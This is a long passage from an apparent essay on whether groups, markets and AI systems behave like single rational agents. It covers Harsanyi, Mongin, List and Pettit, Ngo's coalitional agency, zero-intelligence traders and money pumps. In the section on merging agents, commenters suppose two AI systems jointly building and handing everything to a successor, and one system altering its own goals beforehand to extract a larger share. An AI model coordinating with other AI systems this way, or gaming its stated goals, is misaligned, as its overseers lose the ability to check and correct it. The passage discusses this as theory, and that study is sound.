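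Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that this difficulty is general. If members differ enough in both their probabilities and their utilities, a group can maximise expected utility and respect every unanimous preference only by adopting one member's attitudes.

We can see why by adding up Alice's and Bob's expected utilities directly. With equal weights, an outcome *x* in state *s* contributes

P_A(*s*) × *u*_A(*x*) + P_B(*s*) × *u*_B(*x*)

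to the total. If the station opens, Alice's utility is multiplied by 0.8 and Bob's by 0.2, so hers counts four times as much. If it doesn't open, his counts four times as much as hers. A group that maximised this total would respect every unanimous preference, but it would have no single utility function. An economist could let the group's utility for an outcome depend on the state, as the value of cash depended on inflation in Savage's theory. She would then have the same trouble as Savage's observer, because the group's choices would no longer reveal its probabilities.

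Mongin himself doubted that such agreement deserves much respect. Alice and Bob both want to move only because they disagree about the station, and at least one of them must be badly wrong. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler showed in 2004 that the conflict disappears if the group has to respect unanimous preferences only where members agree about the relevant probabilities. The group's utility is then a weighted sum of the members' utilities, and its probability is a weighted average of their probabilities.

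That gives the group a consistent set of attitudes, but an economist who used them to make predictions could easily be wrong. She would expect the shop to stay where it is, even though both its owners want to move.

Averaging also works badly when people learn something new. With equal weights, the group's probability that the station will open is 0.5. Suppose surveyors appear in the street, and Alice and Bob both think this is four times as likely if the station will open as if it won't. Alice's probability rises to 0.94 and Bob's to 0.5, for an average of 0.72. But updating the group's 0.5 on the same evidence gives 0.8. Averaging before updating gives a different answer from averaging afterward, so the averaged description fails the kind of test that Israeli and Goldenfeld used for cellular automata.

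The group could instead multiply the two probabilities for each possibility, take the square root, and rescale the results to add up to one. This gives 0.8 in either order, but the answer depends on how finely the possibilities are divided. Before the surveyors come, the method gives the station a probability of 0.5. Suppose Alice and Bob then divide "no station" into "a bus depot" and "nothing". Alice gives 0.1 to each, and Bob gives 0.7 to the depot and 0.1 to nothing. The group's probability for the station rises to 0.52, although nobody has learned anything.

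### Three consistent judges

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit studied groups that answer questions with yes or no. For example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable, and all accept that he is liable only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
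| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In a court with several judges, each judge can be consistent while majorities hold that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that he isn't liable. List and Pettit called this the discursive dilemma, generalising a paradox that legal scholars had already found in such courts.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. No procedure can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it has to work for any consistent views the judges hold, count every judge equally, and settle every question by the same rule, using only the judges' answers to that question.

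A court can avoid contradiction by voting only on the two premises and drawing the conclusion from them, which makes the defendant liable, or by voting only on the conclusion, which clears him. A lawyer who knew what all three judges thought would still need to know the court's procedure to predict the verdict. List and Pettit argue that a group can be a consistent agent, but only if it sometimes holds a view that most of its members reject.

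Part of the problem comes from coarse-graining. If a yes counts as a probability of 1 and a no as 0, the judges' answers average ⅔ for a valid contract, ⅔ for a breach and ⅓ for liability. These averages are consistent, and the contradiction appears only when the court rounds each to yes or no. Courts have to round because they must find a defendant either liable or not liable.

### Agents as coalitions

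Economists usually regard results like these as limits on groups. Ngo now thinks the theory of the single agent is also at fault. In March 2025, he proposed looking for a scale-free theory of agency, meaning one that applies at many levels of abstraction. It should describe the parts of a mind, a person, a company and a country in the same terms.

Ngo thought expected utility was productive for single decisions between fixed options, but less useful for agents that learn over time. Learning changes the concepts that an agent uses for both its beliefs and its goals, whereas the theory keeps the two separate. He preferred active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts its own sensations. When a prediction fails, the brain can revise it or act to make it come true. A goal is then a belief so rigid that acting to make it true is easier than revising it. But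 as he understood it, active inference could not describe how goals within one agent compete and bargain with each other, as people's goals seem to.

His main example against weighted sums concerns cake. Suppose Alice's and Bob's utilities are each proportional to how much cake they get, and they want to merge into a single agent that maximises expected utility. By Harsanyi's theorem, the new agent must do one of three things:

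- give all the cake to Alice, because her weight is larger
- give it all to Bob, because his is larger
- be indifferent to how the cake is divided, because the weights are equal

The third agent might do anything, and the smallest bribe could persuade it to give all of Alice's cake to Bob. Tossing a coin for the cake seems fairer, but an agent that maximises expected utility can never prefer the toss to both of its possible results, because it values the toss at their average. The loser would also have a strong incentive to break the agreement. Ngo concluded that the theory offers no way to protect Alice's and Bob's separate interests after they merge.

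Scott Garrabrant, who led the work on logical induction, blames the axiom of independence. It requires someone who prefers one option to another to keep that preference when both are mixed with the same chance of a third. Garrabrant thinks rational agents should be able to commit to values such as fairness, even if this breaks the axiom. For example, a group could maximise the product of its members' expected shares, as John Nash proposed for bargaining. If Alice and another member toss a coin for ten cakes, each expects five, so the toss scores 5 × 5 = 25. Giving all ten to Alice scores 10 × 0 = 0, so the group prefers the toss.

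But if Alice wins, the group should toss again under the same rule, and it would give up a few crumbs each time to do so. Like the tea drinker who paid for every swap, it would keep losing crumbs unless it could bind itself to accept the first result.

### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo's own solution is for agents to bargain over how they will make decisions rather than over the decisions themselves, since they can't foresee every choice they will face. They should prefer a procedure that is incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. Children use such a procedure to share a cake when Alice cuts it and Bob chooses a piece. If she cuts unevenly, he takes the larger piece. A weighted sum isn't incentive-compatible, because Bob can gain by exaggerating how much he likes cake.

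He suggested a different procedure for each of an agent's main tasks:

- *Prediction markets for beliefs.* Suppose two parts of an agent have equal influence on its probability for rain, and one reports 40 per cent. If the other believes 60 per cent, it can report 80 to bring the average to 60. A market like the one in logical induction instead rewards each part for trading on what it really believes.
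- *Auctions for actions.* A complex plan fails unless someone controls all of its steps, so the parts bid for the right to carry out a plan and receive the reward. A part that expects a reward of 8 would lose by bidding 9.
- *Votes for values.* Nothing in the world reveals which values are correct, so no market could settle the bets. Ngo favours drawing one ballot at random. Suppose two parts have equal votes, each values its own favourite at 10 and the other's at 0, and both value a compromise at 7. Voting for their favourites gives each an expected value of 5, so both gain by switching to the compromise.

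Participants can still manipulate these procedures. Ngo admitted that voters could begin with extreme demands to win larger concessions. One commenter noted that a part might mislead its rivals by bidding more than a plan was worth, in order to profit later.

Ngo calls this kind of agent a coalition. Its market prices serve as its beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals. His central hypothesis is that expected utility maximisers who bargain in an idealised way would often settle on something like this arrangement.

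His best support is work by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch showing that agents with different beliefs should bet their influence on whose predictions turn out right. In the earlier railway station example, this means that if the station opens, Alice's utility should count four times as much as Bob's in later decisions. Critch's result is a good reason to expect something like a prediction market, but it doesn't show that bargainers would also choose auctions or random ballots.

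Harsanyi, Mongin, and List and Pettit proved theorems, but Ngo's hypothesis is still part of a research programme, and he called the work vague and tentative. To prove the hypothesis, someone would first have to specify which bargainers it covers, which procedures they can choose from, and what counts as settling on "something like" the arrangement.

### Can two agents do better by merging completely?

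Some of Ngo's readers thought the cake example was unfair to expected utility. One commenter pointed out that if Alice's utility is proportional to her cake, she should give up a certain share for a 50% chance of slightly more than twice as much. An agent that is indifferent to who gets the cake can give it to whoever is easier to serve.

Suppose the merged agent has £12, and a cake costs £1 to deliver to one person and £2 to the other, with each equally likely to be the cheaper one. If they split the money evenly, one gets six cakes and the other three, an average of 4.5. If all the money goes to the cheaper person, each has a 50% chance of getting twelve cakes, so each expects six. The commenter added that if each extra cake is worth less to both of them, maximising an ordinary weighted sum of their utilities will divide the cakes between them.

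Ngo agreed, but replied that the deal fails if the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Both parties have a reason to lie about what it costs to serve them, and whoever learns they will get nothing has a reason to back out. A friend of Alice's could also offer the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's money to her. Ngo thinks these problems suggest that the theory is missing something, though most economists would call them practical details.

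The commenter's arithmetic refutes the claim that a weighted sum must leave Alice or Bob worse off, as judged in advance, but it doesn't address the objection about trust, which matters more for predicting what actual groups do.

Another commenter argued more generally that two AI systems would merge into a single maximiser of expected utility. An agreement is efficient if no other would make one party better off without making the other worse off. The commenter reasoned that the systems would be foolish to choose an inefficient agreement, and that every efficient one maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The second claim is a standard theorem if the parties can use lotteries and agree about the probabilities. If they disagree, as Alice and Bob do about the station, an efficient agreement will generally have to shift influence between them as events unfold.

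Ngo compared the merger to a marriage. If each spouse is responsible for some decisions, their choices will sometimes conflict, which is inefficient. They could avoid this by making one of them a dictator who takes the other's wishes into account. But few people would trust a spouse with that much power, since nothing would stop the dictator from ignoring those wishes later. Countries accept the inefficiency of democracy for the same reason.

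The commenter replied that machines might guarantee such a deal. Two AI systems could jointly build a successor, check that it runs the agreed program, and hand over everything they own. Ngo thought this would work only if their goals were written explicitly in their code, and not if the code were a neural network that nobody could interpret. A system might also change itself before the merger so that it really did become furious without cake, and then demand a larger share.

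By the end of the exchange, Ngo thought that how easily agents merge depends more on whether others can tell what their goals are than on whether they maximise expected utility. He noted that companies, which come fairly close to having the single goal of making money for shareholders, can merge by acquisition, while democratic countries find merging much harder.

A third critic questioned whether agents need to be coalitions. A simple chess program searches through possible moves and scores the positions with a fixed formula, so it has clear goals and no parts that bargain. If every agent consists of smaller agents, the division also never ends. Ngo replied that it stops at parts with very narrow tasks, such as picking up a cup within the next second, and that he was willing to describe these parts as maximising utility. This is sensible, but it treats the lowest level differently from the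 others, so the theory is less scale-free than its name suggests.

The same critic cited the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like a jellyfish but is a colony of small organisms specialised for floating, stinging, digesting and reproducing. They cooperate so closely that an observer can treat the colony as one animal. The critic expected any highly capable agent to be like this, with parts that could be treated as mechanical components. Where that is true, describing the whole as a single agent works because conflict among the parts no longer affects what the whole does.

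### Ngo's change of view

The August essay *Agent foundations* (Altair 2025) describes its field as studying a real phenomenon by almost entirely mathematical methods. In a discussion of the essay, a critic of the field quoted Ngo's old reply about sociologists and investors as a warning against imitating physics. Ngo responded in about September or October 2025 that his position had changed dramatically over the previous few years. He now basically endorsed something very close to realism about rationality, though he said he would need to reread his own essay to know how close. He also thought people should treat sociology, ethics and related subjects much more like physics.

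He gave no reasons in that comment, and when someone asked for an explanation he linked to what he called the closest thing he had to one. He does give a reason in his March 2025 proposal, which is that he saw so many similarities between how minds, companies, countries and civilisations work that he strongly expected the eventual theory to be scale-free. As evidence, these similarities have the same weakness as the analogies both sides used in 2018, because he chose them himself and hasn't yet used them to make a prediction that could fail.

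The change is also only partial, because Ngo still expects the ideal limit to be a poor guide. He thinks coalitions and agents like AIXI become alike only when an agent can plan in the real world as precisely as the best chess programs plan in chess. He thinks this is well beyond what he would call superintelligence, and that coalitions are the better model until then.

### Agents made of agents

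Filan (2024), in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, interviewed a researcher with a similar aim. Kulveit leads the Alignment of Complex Systems group, which studies systems made up of people and AIs. In an essay written as a conversation with the language model Claude, Jan Kulveit (2024), in *Hierarchical Agency*, argues that AI safety lacks a good mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents. He wants one that meets three conditions:

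1. A group and its members are the same type of mathematical object. A theory in which agents vote and produce a contract fails, because a contract isn't an agent.
2. The theory can describe real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a company that gains power at its employees' expense.
3. The objects represent something like beliefs and goals.

Game theory fails the first condition, since a coalition of players is usually a different kind of object from a player. Kulveit still uses game theory as his example of success. Before mathematicians developed it, he says, knowledge of conflict and cooperation was scattered among books on war, gambling and ethics, and most people would have doubted that mathematics could help. The comparison shows that such a theory could exist where few people expect one, but knowledge of many other subjects has stayed scattered.

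Kulveit has no satisfactory account of what makes a collection of agents into an agent. For now he uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of whether attributing beliefs and goals to the collection helps to predict its behaviour. A company probably passes this test and a crowd in a shopping centre probably doesn't. Even a weak group, such as a university's tea appreciation society, can be an agent in this sense.

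A reviewer of the essay made the question precise with a toy model, in which a choice counts as intentional if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it the single best option. Suppose two people each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose to toss. Each person's choice can be intentional. If the first wants to match the second but expects him to counter any definite choice, tossing is her best option, and the second may reason similarly. But the pair's choice can't be intentional, because no utility function makes two tosses the single best option for the pair. The value of two tosses is the average of the four possible results, and the pair could directly choose a result at least as good as that average.

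The reviewer called this model extremely simplistic, and it allows any beliefs and utilities that fit. But it is enough to prove that a group of agents isn't necessarily an agent.

### A theorem about layers

Bennett (2024), in *Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?*, proves a different kind of result about levels. He describes a system as a stack of layers, such as cells, organs and an organism, and treats a policy at any layer as a set of commitments. A policy's weakness is the number of ways to add commitments to it without contradiction, including adding none. If three compatible commitments are available, a policy that makes none of them has a weakness of 2³ = 8. Making one reduces the weakness to 4, and making two reduces it to 2.

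Each of these possible additions supplies at most one term to the vocabulary of the layer above. A statement in that layer is a set of terms, so if the lower policy has weakness *W*, the upper layer has at most 2ᵂ statements. Bennett measures the upper layer's adaptability by how many statements its weakest correct policy leaves open, minus the number of correct outputs its task requires. His theorem, which he calls the Law of the Stack, is

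adaptability + number of correct outputs ≤ 2ᵂ

In the example, the first commitment at the lower layer reduces the limit from 256 to 16, and the second reduces it to 4. The upper layer therefore can't be adaptable if the lower layer is very rigid.

The theorem is exact, but the limit it sets is usually very loose. A lower policy with a weakness of only 40 allows about a trillion statements above it. Bennett argues that computers adapt less efficiently than living things because engineers fix their hardware in advance. But fixed hardware can still leave very many possibilities open, so the theorem doesn't show that this limit holds computers back. He also applies the idea to armies that let junior officers depart from detailed orders, and to planned economies, but describes such cases as thought experiments, not empirical proof.

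In Bennett's framework, a group can have a common policy only if the policies acceptable to its parts overlap. Suppose a sales department can work with delivery times of two to six weeks and a factory with five to nine. They can agree on five or six. If head office forbids the sales department to promise more than four weeks, no common policy remains, although each department could still carry on by itself. Bennett compares this to cancer, in which cells stop functioning as part of the body and act independently.

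Neither the condition nor the theorem shows that a group's choices will fit a single set of probabilities and utilities. The three judges had plenty of freedom, but their court still contradicted itself.

### Cooperation among millions

Even a correct scale-free theory might predict little about large groups. One of Ngo's commenters granted that such a theory could explain how agents adapt to competition and to the resources that computing requires. For example, companies could make ten-year investments if no rival could bankrupt them sooner, and ants in a colony would cooperate because they survive or die together. But this wouldn't explain how millions of people can form a country, defeat other countries and send a few of them to the Moon. The commenter thought that predicting this also requires facts about how people generalise their values, since at some level of intelligence people begin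 to extend their values far beyond the groups in which they evolved.

Another commenter doubted that agency is the same at every scale. The cells of an animal pass on their genes together or not at all, so evolution gives them a strong reason to cooperate, whereas members of a community can prosper at one another's expense. Small communities where everyone knows everyone else also work without the rules and officials that large ones need.

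A defender of a scale-free theory could treat the pattern of selection and the way people generalise their values as inputs from which the theory calculates how a group behaves. But the theory might then resemble the Price equation, which is correct for every population but needs new measurements for each one. To do better, Ngo would have to measure something in one kind of group, such as how quickly a committee shifts influence towards members whose forecasts come true, and use that measurement to predict what a company or a country will do.

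## Markets made of imperfectly rational people

Filan thought a model of a market could still hold if some traders were irrational, as long as their mistakes were uncorrelated. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker had gone further, arguing that a market can behave sensibly even if nobody in it is trying to.

### Buyers who choose at random

Becker imagined shoppers who spend their whole budget but choose at random among the combinations of goods they can afford. Suppose a shopper has £100 to divide between bread, at £1 a loaf, and everything else. He is equally likely to buy any amount from 0 to 100 loaves, so he buys 50 on average. If the price rises to £2, he can afford at most 50 loaves and buys 25 on average. Demand falls because the higher price removes half of his options.

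The choices don't have to be equally likely. Peck (2006) gives the general formula for a random buyer's average purchases:

average demand = *ā* × *I* / *p*

Here *I* is income, *p* is the price and *ā* is the average share of income spent on the good, which is one half in Becker's case. A person who maximised a certain standard utility function would always spend the share *ā* on the good, and so buy exactly this amount. The average demand of many random shoppers therefore looks like the demand of one rational shopper, even though none of them behaves like her.

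A single shopper is much less predictable. When the price doubles, there is one chance in four that he buys more bread than before. But the average of 100 independent shoppers will typically be within about 3 loaves of 50 at the lower price and within about 1.5 loaves of 25 at the higher one, so it is almost certain to fall. Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", in words that Tubaro (2009) quotes in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*

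This depends on the shoppers' choices being independent. If everyone in a town copied the same random shopper, 10,000 people would be as erratic as one, and total demand would still have one chance in four of rising with the price. Weaker connections also matter. If the correlation between any two shoppers' purchases is ρ, the typical error of the average over *n* shoppers is

σ × √(1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ)

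where σ, the typical error of one shopper, is about 29 loaves at the lower price. With 10,000 independent shoppers, the average is typically within 0.3 loaves of 50. With a correlation of only 0.1, the typical error is about 9 loaves, and adding more shoppers can't reduce it any further.

Becker's argument also assumes that the average share *ā* stays the same when the price changes. Suppose people take a high price as a sign of quality, and the average share they spend on a wine rises from 40 per cent at £1 to 90 per cent at £2. They then buy 45 bottles on average instead of 40, so a limited budget doesn't by itself guarantee that demand falls when the price rises.

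Israel Kirzner raised a different objection in 1962, which an essay on the economics site Econlib recounts. Becker's shoppers take prices as given, but if everyone did, nobody would change a price and the market couldn't reach equilibrium. Kirzner thought at least some people must be acting purposefully. Becker had avoided the problem by assuming an imaginary auctioneer who adjusts prices until supply equals demand. As Sunder (2022) points out in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, this assumption left out the rules people trade under in real markets.

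### Zero-intelligence traders

After the stock market crash of 1987, which many people blamed on computer trading, Shyam Sunder taught a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University. His students wrote programs to trade with one another and asked him to enter one of his own. He and Dan Gode wrote a single line of code that chose prices at random, then ran a market in which all twelve traders were copies of it. Prices settled close to the level economic theory predicts. Gode and Sunder assumed they had made a programming error and spent months looking for it.

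They published a full experiment as Gode and Sunder (1993), *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. The market was a double auction, in which buyers can announce bids and sellers can announce asking prices at any time, and a sale takes place as soon as a bid meets or exceeds an asking price. Each buyer had a private value for every unit he could buy, and each seller a private cost for every unit she could sell. According to Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, Gode and Sunder used five different patterns of supply and demand and compared three kinds of trader:

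- business students, who traded for four minutes at a time
- programs that chose any price from 1 to 200 at random
- programs that also chose at random, but never at a price that would cause them a loss

They measured efficiency, which is the traders' total gains as a share of the largest possible total. Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, gives the averages:

| Traders | Efficiency |
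|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 78.3% |
| Random, no losses | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

Programs that traded at random but couldn't make a loss did slightly better than the students. Gode and Sunder concluded that human motives and mental abilities had at best a minor effect on efficiency in this kind of market.

Avoiding losses isn't enough to produce this result. In an example Tubaro uses, five buyers value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers have costs of 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. If the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, nobody loses, but the total gain is only 5. The total gain is largest, at 24 − 9 = 15, when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs and the others don't trade.

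The auction is likely to produce close to the best outcome because it gives priority to the highest bid. If buyers bid at random between 0 and their value, a buyer with a value of 10 will outbid a buyer with a value of 2 nine times out of ten. So the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs tend to trade first and leave. The remaining traders have values and costs closer to the equilibrium price, so the last sales take place near it.

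Gode and Sunder also proved how inefficient such markets can be in the worst case. Suppose a seller with no costs has one item, which is worth 1 to one buyer and β to a very large number of others. Each bids at random up to his value, and the highest bid wins. With so many rivals, the best of their bids is almost exactly β, so the first buyer wins with probability 1 − β. Expected efficiency is

(1 − β) × 1 + β × β = 1 − β + β²

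Efficiency is 91 per cent when the rivals value the item at 0.1, because they rarely win, and also when they value it at 0.9, because they usually win but little is lost when they do. It is lowest, at 75 per cent, when β is one half. Sunder reports that the limit rises to 81 per cent when sellers name prices too, if there are many rounds of bidding. With only one round it is 50 per cent, because a random bid is often below a random asking price.

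These are error bounds of the kind Filan hoped for. They limit the damage individual mistakes can do, whatever the rivals' values are. But they are fairly loose and apply to a simplified market where everyone bids independently.

### Where random traders succeed and fail

Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten objected that whether the programs found the equilibrium price depended on the shape of supply and demand. Their paper *Zero is Not Enough* showed that random traders' average price can be far from equilibrium when supply and demand are asymmetric, and that the size of the gap can be predicted from simple probability. They simulated four kinds of market, and prices converged to equilibrium only in the symmetric kind that Gode and Sunder had used.

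For instance, suppose every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should drive the price down to 50. But random sellers ask for anything from 50 to 200, so the average price is above 50. Cliff and Bruten found that programs that aim for a profit margin and adjust it after seeing recent bids and sales reach the equilibrium price more reliably.

Their criticism is about prices and doesn't refute the efficiency result. In the example, efficiency is 100 per cent as long as every buyer who values the good at more than 50 gets it, whatever he pays, because a higher price only moves money from buyers to sellers. Since efficiency doesn't depend on how the gains are divided, one can predict it well without being able to predict what anyone will earn.

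Duffy describes an experiment by Paul Brewer and colleagues in which human traders found the equilibrium but random traders didn't. Every buyer and seller who traded immediately received a replacement unit with the same value or cost, so the keenest traders never left the market, and random traders' prices showed no tendency to settle. According to *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling*, the original result also depends on allowing traders to keep drawing new random prices. If they can't, avoiding losses is no longer enough to make the market efficient, and traders who learn do much better than random ones.

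In one case the random model predicted people's behaviour better than the standard theory did. Suppose the equilibrium price is 80 and the government forbids prices above 120. According to the standard theory, this ceiling should not affect prices, but in experiments with people such a ceiling lowered them. It also lowers prices among random traders, because it rules out the highest asking prices. A seller with a cost of 60 who chooses at random between 60 and 200 asks for 130 on average, but with the ceiling she asks for 90 on average. Ladley reports that Gode and Sunder's simulations reproduced five of the seven effects of price controls that earlier experiments had found. When experimenters introduced the ceiling after the market had settled, it had no effect on people, presumably because they had already learned what price to expect.

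*The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets* (Farmer, Patelli and Zovko, 2005) uses data from the London Stock Exchange to test a model in which traders place orders at random. The model needs measurements of how often orders arrive, just as the Price equation needs counts of offspring. But it predicts other quantities, such as the gap between the best buying and selling prices, so the data could have contradicted it.

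Tubaro disputes that the programs had zero intelligence. Gode and Sunder treated the rule against losses as a budget constraint that the market imposes. But a woman with £100 who thinks a loaf is worth £3 can afford to pay £5 for it, and only her own judgement, not the shopkeeper, will stop her. Gode and Sunder could block loss-making bids because they had assigned the values themselves. Duffy adds that in other auction experiments, people sometimes bid more than their own values.

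This is a good objection to crediting the market with the whole rise from 78.3 to 98.7 per cent. It doesn't affect the comparison between the second kind of program and the students, which shows that traders don't need to maximise anything as long as they know what a good is worth to them and refuse to pay more.

Gode and Sunder also made their traders buy their most valuable unit first, which Tubaro considers another small piece of rationality. But they got similar results when each trader had only one unit.

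Antoni Bosch-Domènech and Sunder linked several such markets in a chain, with producers at one end, consumers at the other and, in between, middlemen who had to buy and resell at the same moment. Errors didn't accumulate in chains of two, five or ten markets. Prices in every market quickly reached the predicted level, and efficiency was close to 100 per cent. When middlemen could build up stocks or sell goods they didn't yet have, prices stayed close to equilibrium but efficiency fell in long chains. So the number of levels mattered less than whether the rules stopped mistakes at one level from building up.

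### Rational people in an irregular market

The converse question is whether rational individuals guarantee an orderly market. They don't, and two people and two goods are enough to show why. A farmer owns 180 sacks of wheat, and a weaver owns 450 metres of cloth. The farmer only wants equal numbers of sacks and metres, and the weaver wants four metres with every sack. Each sells what he owns at the going price and buys as many complete sets as he can. If cloth costs £1 a metre, they want these amounts of wheat:

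| Price of wheat | Farmer | Weaver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50p | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| £1 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| £2 | 120 | 75 | 195 |

Total demand rises with the price. When wheat becomes more expensive, the weaver buys less, but the farmer becomes richer and buys more. Supply equals demand at £1, but the market won't return to that price if anything disturbs it. At £2 there is a shortage, which pushes the price higher, and at 50p there is a surplus, which pushes it lower.

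The pair also can't be a single rational shopper. At £2 a sack, they buy 195 sacks and 420 metres for £810, when 160 sacks and 460 metres would have cost £780. At 50p a sack, they buy 160 sacks and 460 metres for £540, when the other combination would have cost £517.50. Both times they choose the more expensive combination, so no utility function fits both choices.

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the early 1970s that such behaviour can take almost any form. Excess demand is the amount of each good that people want to buy beyond what they already own. If everyone is rational, and a small change in prices causes only a small change in what each person wants, then three things are true of total excess demand:

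- It changes smoothly with prices, without jumps.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price and every income changes nothing.
- Its total value is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.

By the theorem, these are the only general restrictions. As long as no price is too close to zero, any pattern that meets them is the total excess demand of some group of perfectly rational consumers, and the group needs no more members than there are goods. An economist who knows only that everyone is rational therefore can't conclude that demand for a good falls when its price rises, that there is only one equilibrium, or that the market will reach one.

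The theorem doesn't show that real markets are this irregular, because it allows any combination of tastes and possessions, however strange. In 1983 Werner Hildenbrand proved that total demand must fall as prices rise if everyone has the same consistent tastes, incomes don't depend on prices, and higher incomes are always less common than lower ones. But this regularity comes partly from the distribution of income, not from rationality alone.

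### When one consumer can stand for everyone

Many economic models avoid these difficulties by treating all consumers as a single one. In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman found the condition under which total demand depends only on prices and total income, whoever has the money. Each person's demand for a good must have the form

*xᵢ* = *aᵢ*(*p*) + *b*(*p*) × *mᵢ*

where *p* stands for all the prices and *mᵢ* is the person's income. The first term can differ from person to person, but *b* must be the same for everyone. Adding up the demands gives

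total demand = Σ*aᵢ*(*p*) + *b*(*p*) × total income

so an economist can ignore how income is distributed. In other words, everyone must spend an extra pound in the same way.

The farmer and the weaver don't meet this condition. When wheat costs £1 a sack, the farmer spends 50p of an extra pound on wheat and the weaver spends 20p. Moving £10 from the weaver to the farmer therefore raises total demand for wheat by three sacks, although total income hasn't changed. Becker's random shoppers meet the condition on average, because each spends half of any extra pound on bread. So a crowd of people choosing at random can have a rational representative even when two perfectly rational people can't.

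Gorman's condition, like lumpability, specifies exactly when the omitted details don't matter, and it is just as strict. It is rarely met, because a poor family will usually spend more of an extra pound on food than a millionaire will. Harsanyi's theorem describes what a group's preferences must be if the group is a rational agent, but Gorman's condition implies that we should rarely expect a whole population's purchases to look like those of a single rational agent.

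### How consistent people are

Economists can also test individuals directly. Suppose someone spends £100 on two goods, first at prices of £1 and £2 and then at £2 and £1. If both times he chooses a combination he could have bought at the other prices with money left over, he has contradicted himself, as the farmer and weaver did. A person who chooses at random will do this one time in nine. With 25 sets of prices there are 300 pairs to compare, so a random chooser will almost certainly contradict himself at least once. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments on individual demand that compare people with random buyers of Becker's kind.

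In 2014 Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman published a large test of this sort, with 1,182 adults from a Dutch survey panel. Each person divided money between two accounts 25 times, knowing that only one account would pay out and that each was equally likely to. The exchange rate between the accounts changed each time.

Choi and colleagues scored each person by how far they would have to shrink his budgets to remove the contradictions in his choices. Someone who never contradicts himself scores 1. The farmer and weaver, treated as one shopper making two choices, would score 0.96, because their budgets would have to shrink by just under 4 per cent. The average person in the experiment scored 0.881, which means shrinking the budgets by about 12 per cent.

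People with more education or higher incomes were more consistent, as were younger people and men. A consistency score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes and education. This suggests that the test measures something that matters outside the laboratory, though the study can't show that consistency makes people richer.

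This evidence suggests that most people are neither ideal agents nor random choosers. But a high score doesn't prove good judgement. Someone who always puts everything in the first account will score 1, even when the second account would pay a higher return with the same probability. The score also measures the size of a person's inconsistencies, not the direction of his errors. To judge Filan's claim, an economist would need to know whether people tend to err in the same direction, and whether others in the market correct or copy the error.

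### Shared mistakes

Ernst Fehr and Jean-Robert Tyran argued in 2005 that the effect of a few irrational people depends on which response is most profitable for the others. Suppose that the right price for every shop in a town falls by £10, but one shop in five ignores the change. If the other shops cut their prices by the full £10 regardless, the average price would be £2 too high.

Now suppose it pays each of the other shops to match nine-tenths of any gap between the average price and the right one. Economists call this strategic complementarity. If the average is *m* pounds too high, then

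*m* = 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.9*m*

so *m* is about 7.14. Prices have fallen by less than a third of the right amount, although four shops in five are perfectly rational. If it pays the rational shops to move the other way instead, setting their prices below the right level by nine-tenths of the gap, the average is only about £1.16 too high. This is strategic substitutability, and here a rational majority corrects most of the mistake.

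In later experiments, Fehr and Tyran had people set prices in both situations and found that prices adjusted to a change in the money supply much more slowly when people profited from imitating one another. If mistakes are independent and equally likely in both directions, they nearly cancel in a large market, so there is little for anyone to imitate. A bias shared by even a small minority causes problems because it does not cancel.

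Financial bubbles can form when traders rely on the same information. Suppose an asset pays 10p on average in each of ten periods and is then worthless. It is worth £1 at the start, 90p after one payment, and so on. In experiments with inexperienced people, the price typically starts too low, rises far above this value, and then crashes. Duffy describes how he and Utku Ünver reproduced this pattern under the usual auction rules with traders who acted almost at random, except that each partly based his prices on the previous period's average price. This meant that all the traders' errors depended on the same number.

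Duffy and Ünver chose the strength of this effect to fit the human data, so the match is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been. They also dropped the rule against paying more than the asset was worth, a rule that would have made a bubble impossible. Common biases don't always do harm. Sunder reports that in other simulated asset markets, traders who all used rules of thumb known to be biased reached the same equilibrium as traders who calculated probabilities correctly.

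Filan was therefore right about some markets, but uncorrelated errors aren't always enough. Cliff and Bruten's random traders erred independently and still missed the equilibrium price, because their errors didn't average out to zero. Tubaro notes that Gode and Sunder's results, together with the theorem of Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu, suggest that individual rationality is neither necessary nor sufficient for regularity in the aggregate. Budgets, trading rules and the distribution of income can produce that regularity instead. So an economist who finds that demand falls as prices rise has learned very little about whether the buyers are rational, and would have to study their individual choices to find out.

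## Whether trained AI systems fit the rational-agent model

Gode and Sunder's random traders did well because the rules of their market kept them from making losses. An AI system acting in the open world has no such protection. Some AI safety researchers have concluded that very capable systems will come to resemble idealised rational agents, because anyone dealing with them could exploit inconsistencies in their preferences.

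### Money pumps

The series of swaps that left the tea drinker three pence poorer is what philosophers call a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, strongly enough to pay £1 for each swap. If it starts with A, a trader can offer it C, then B, then A again, leaving it £3 poorer.

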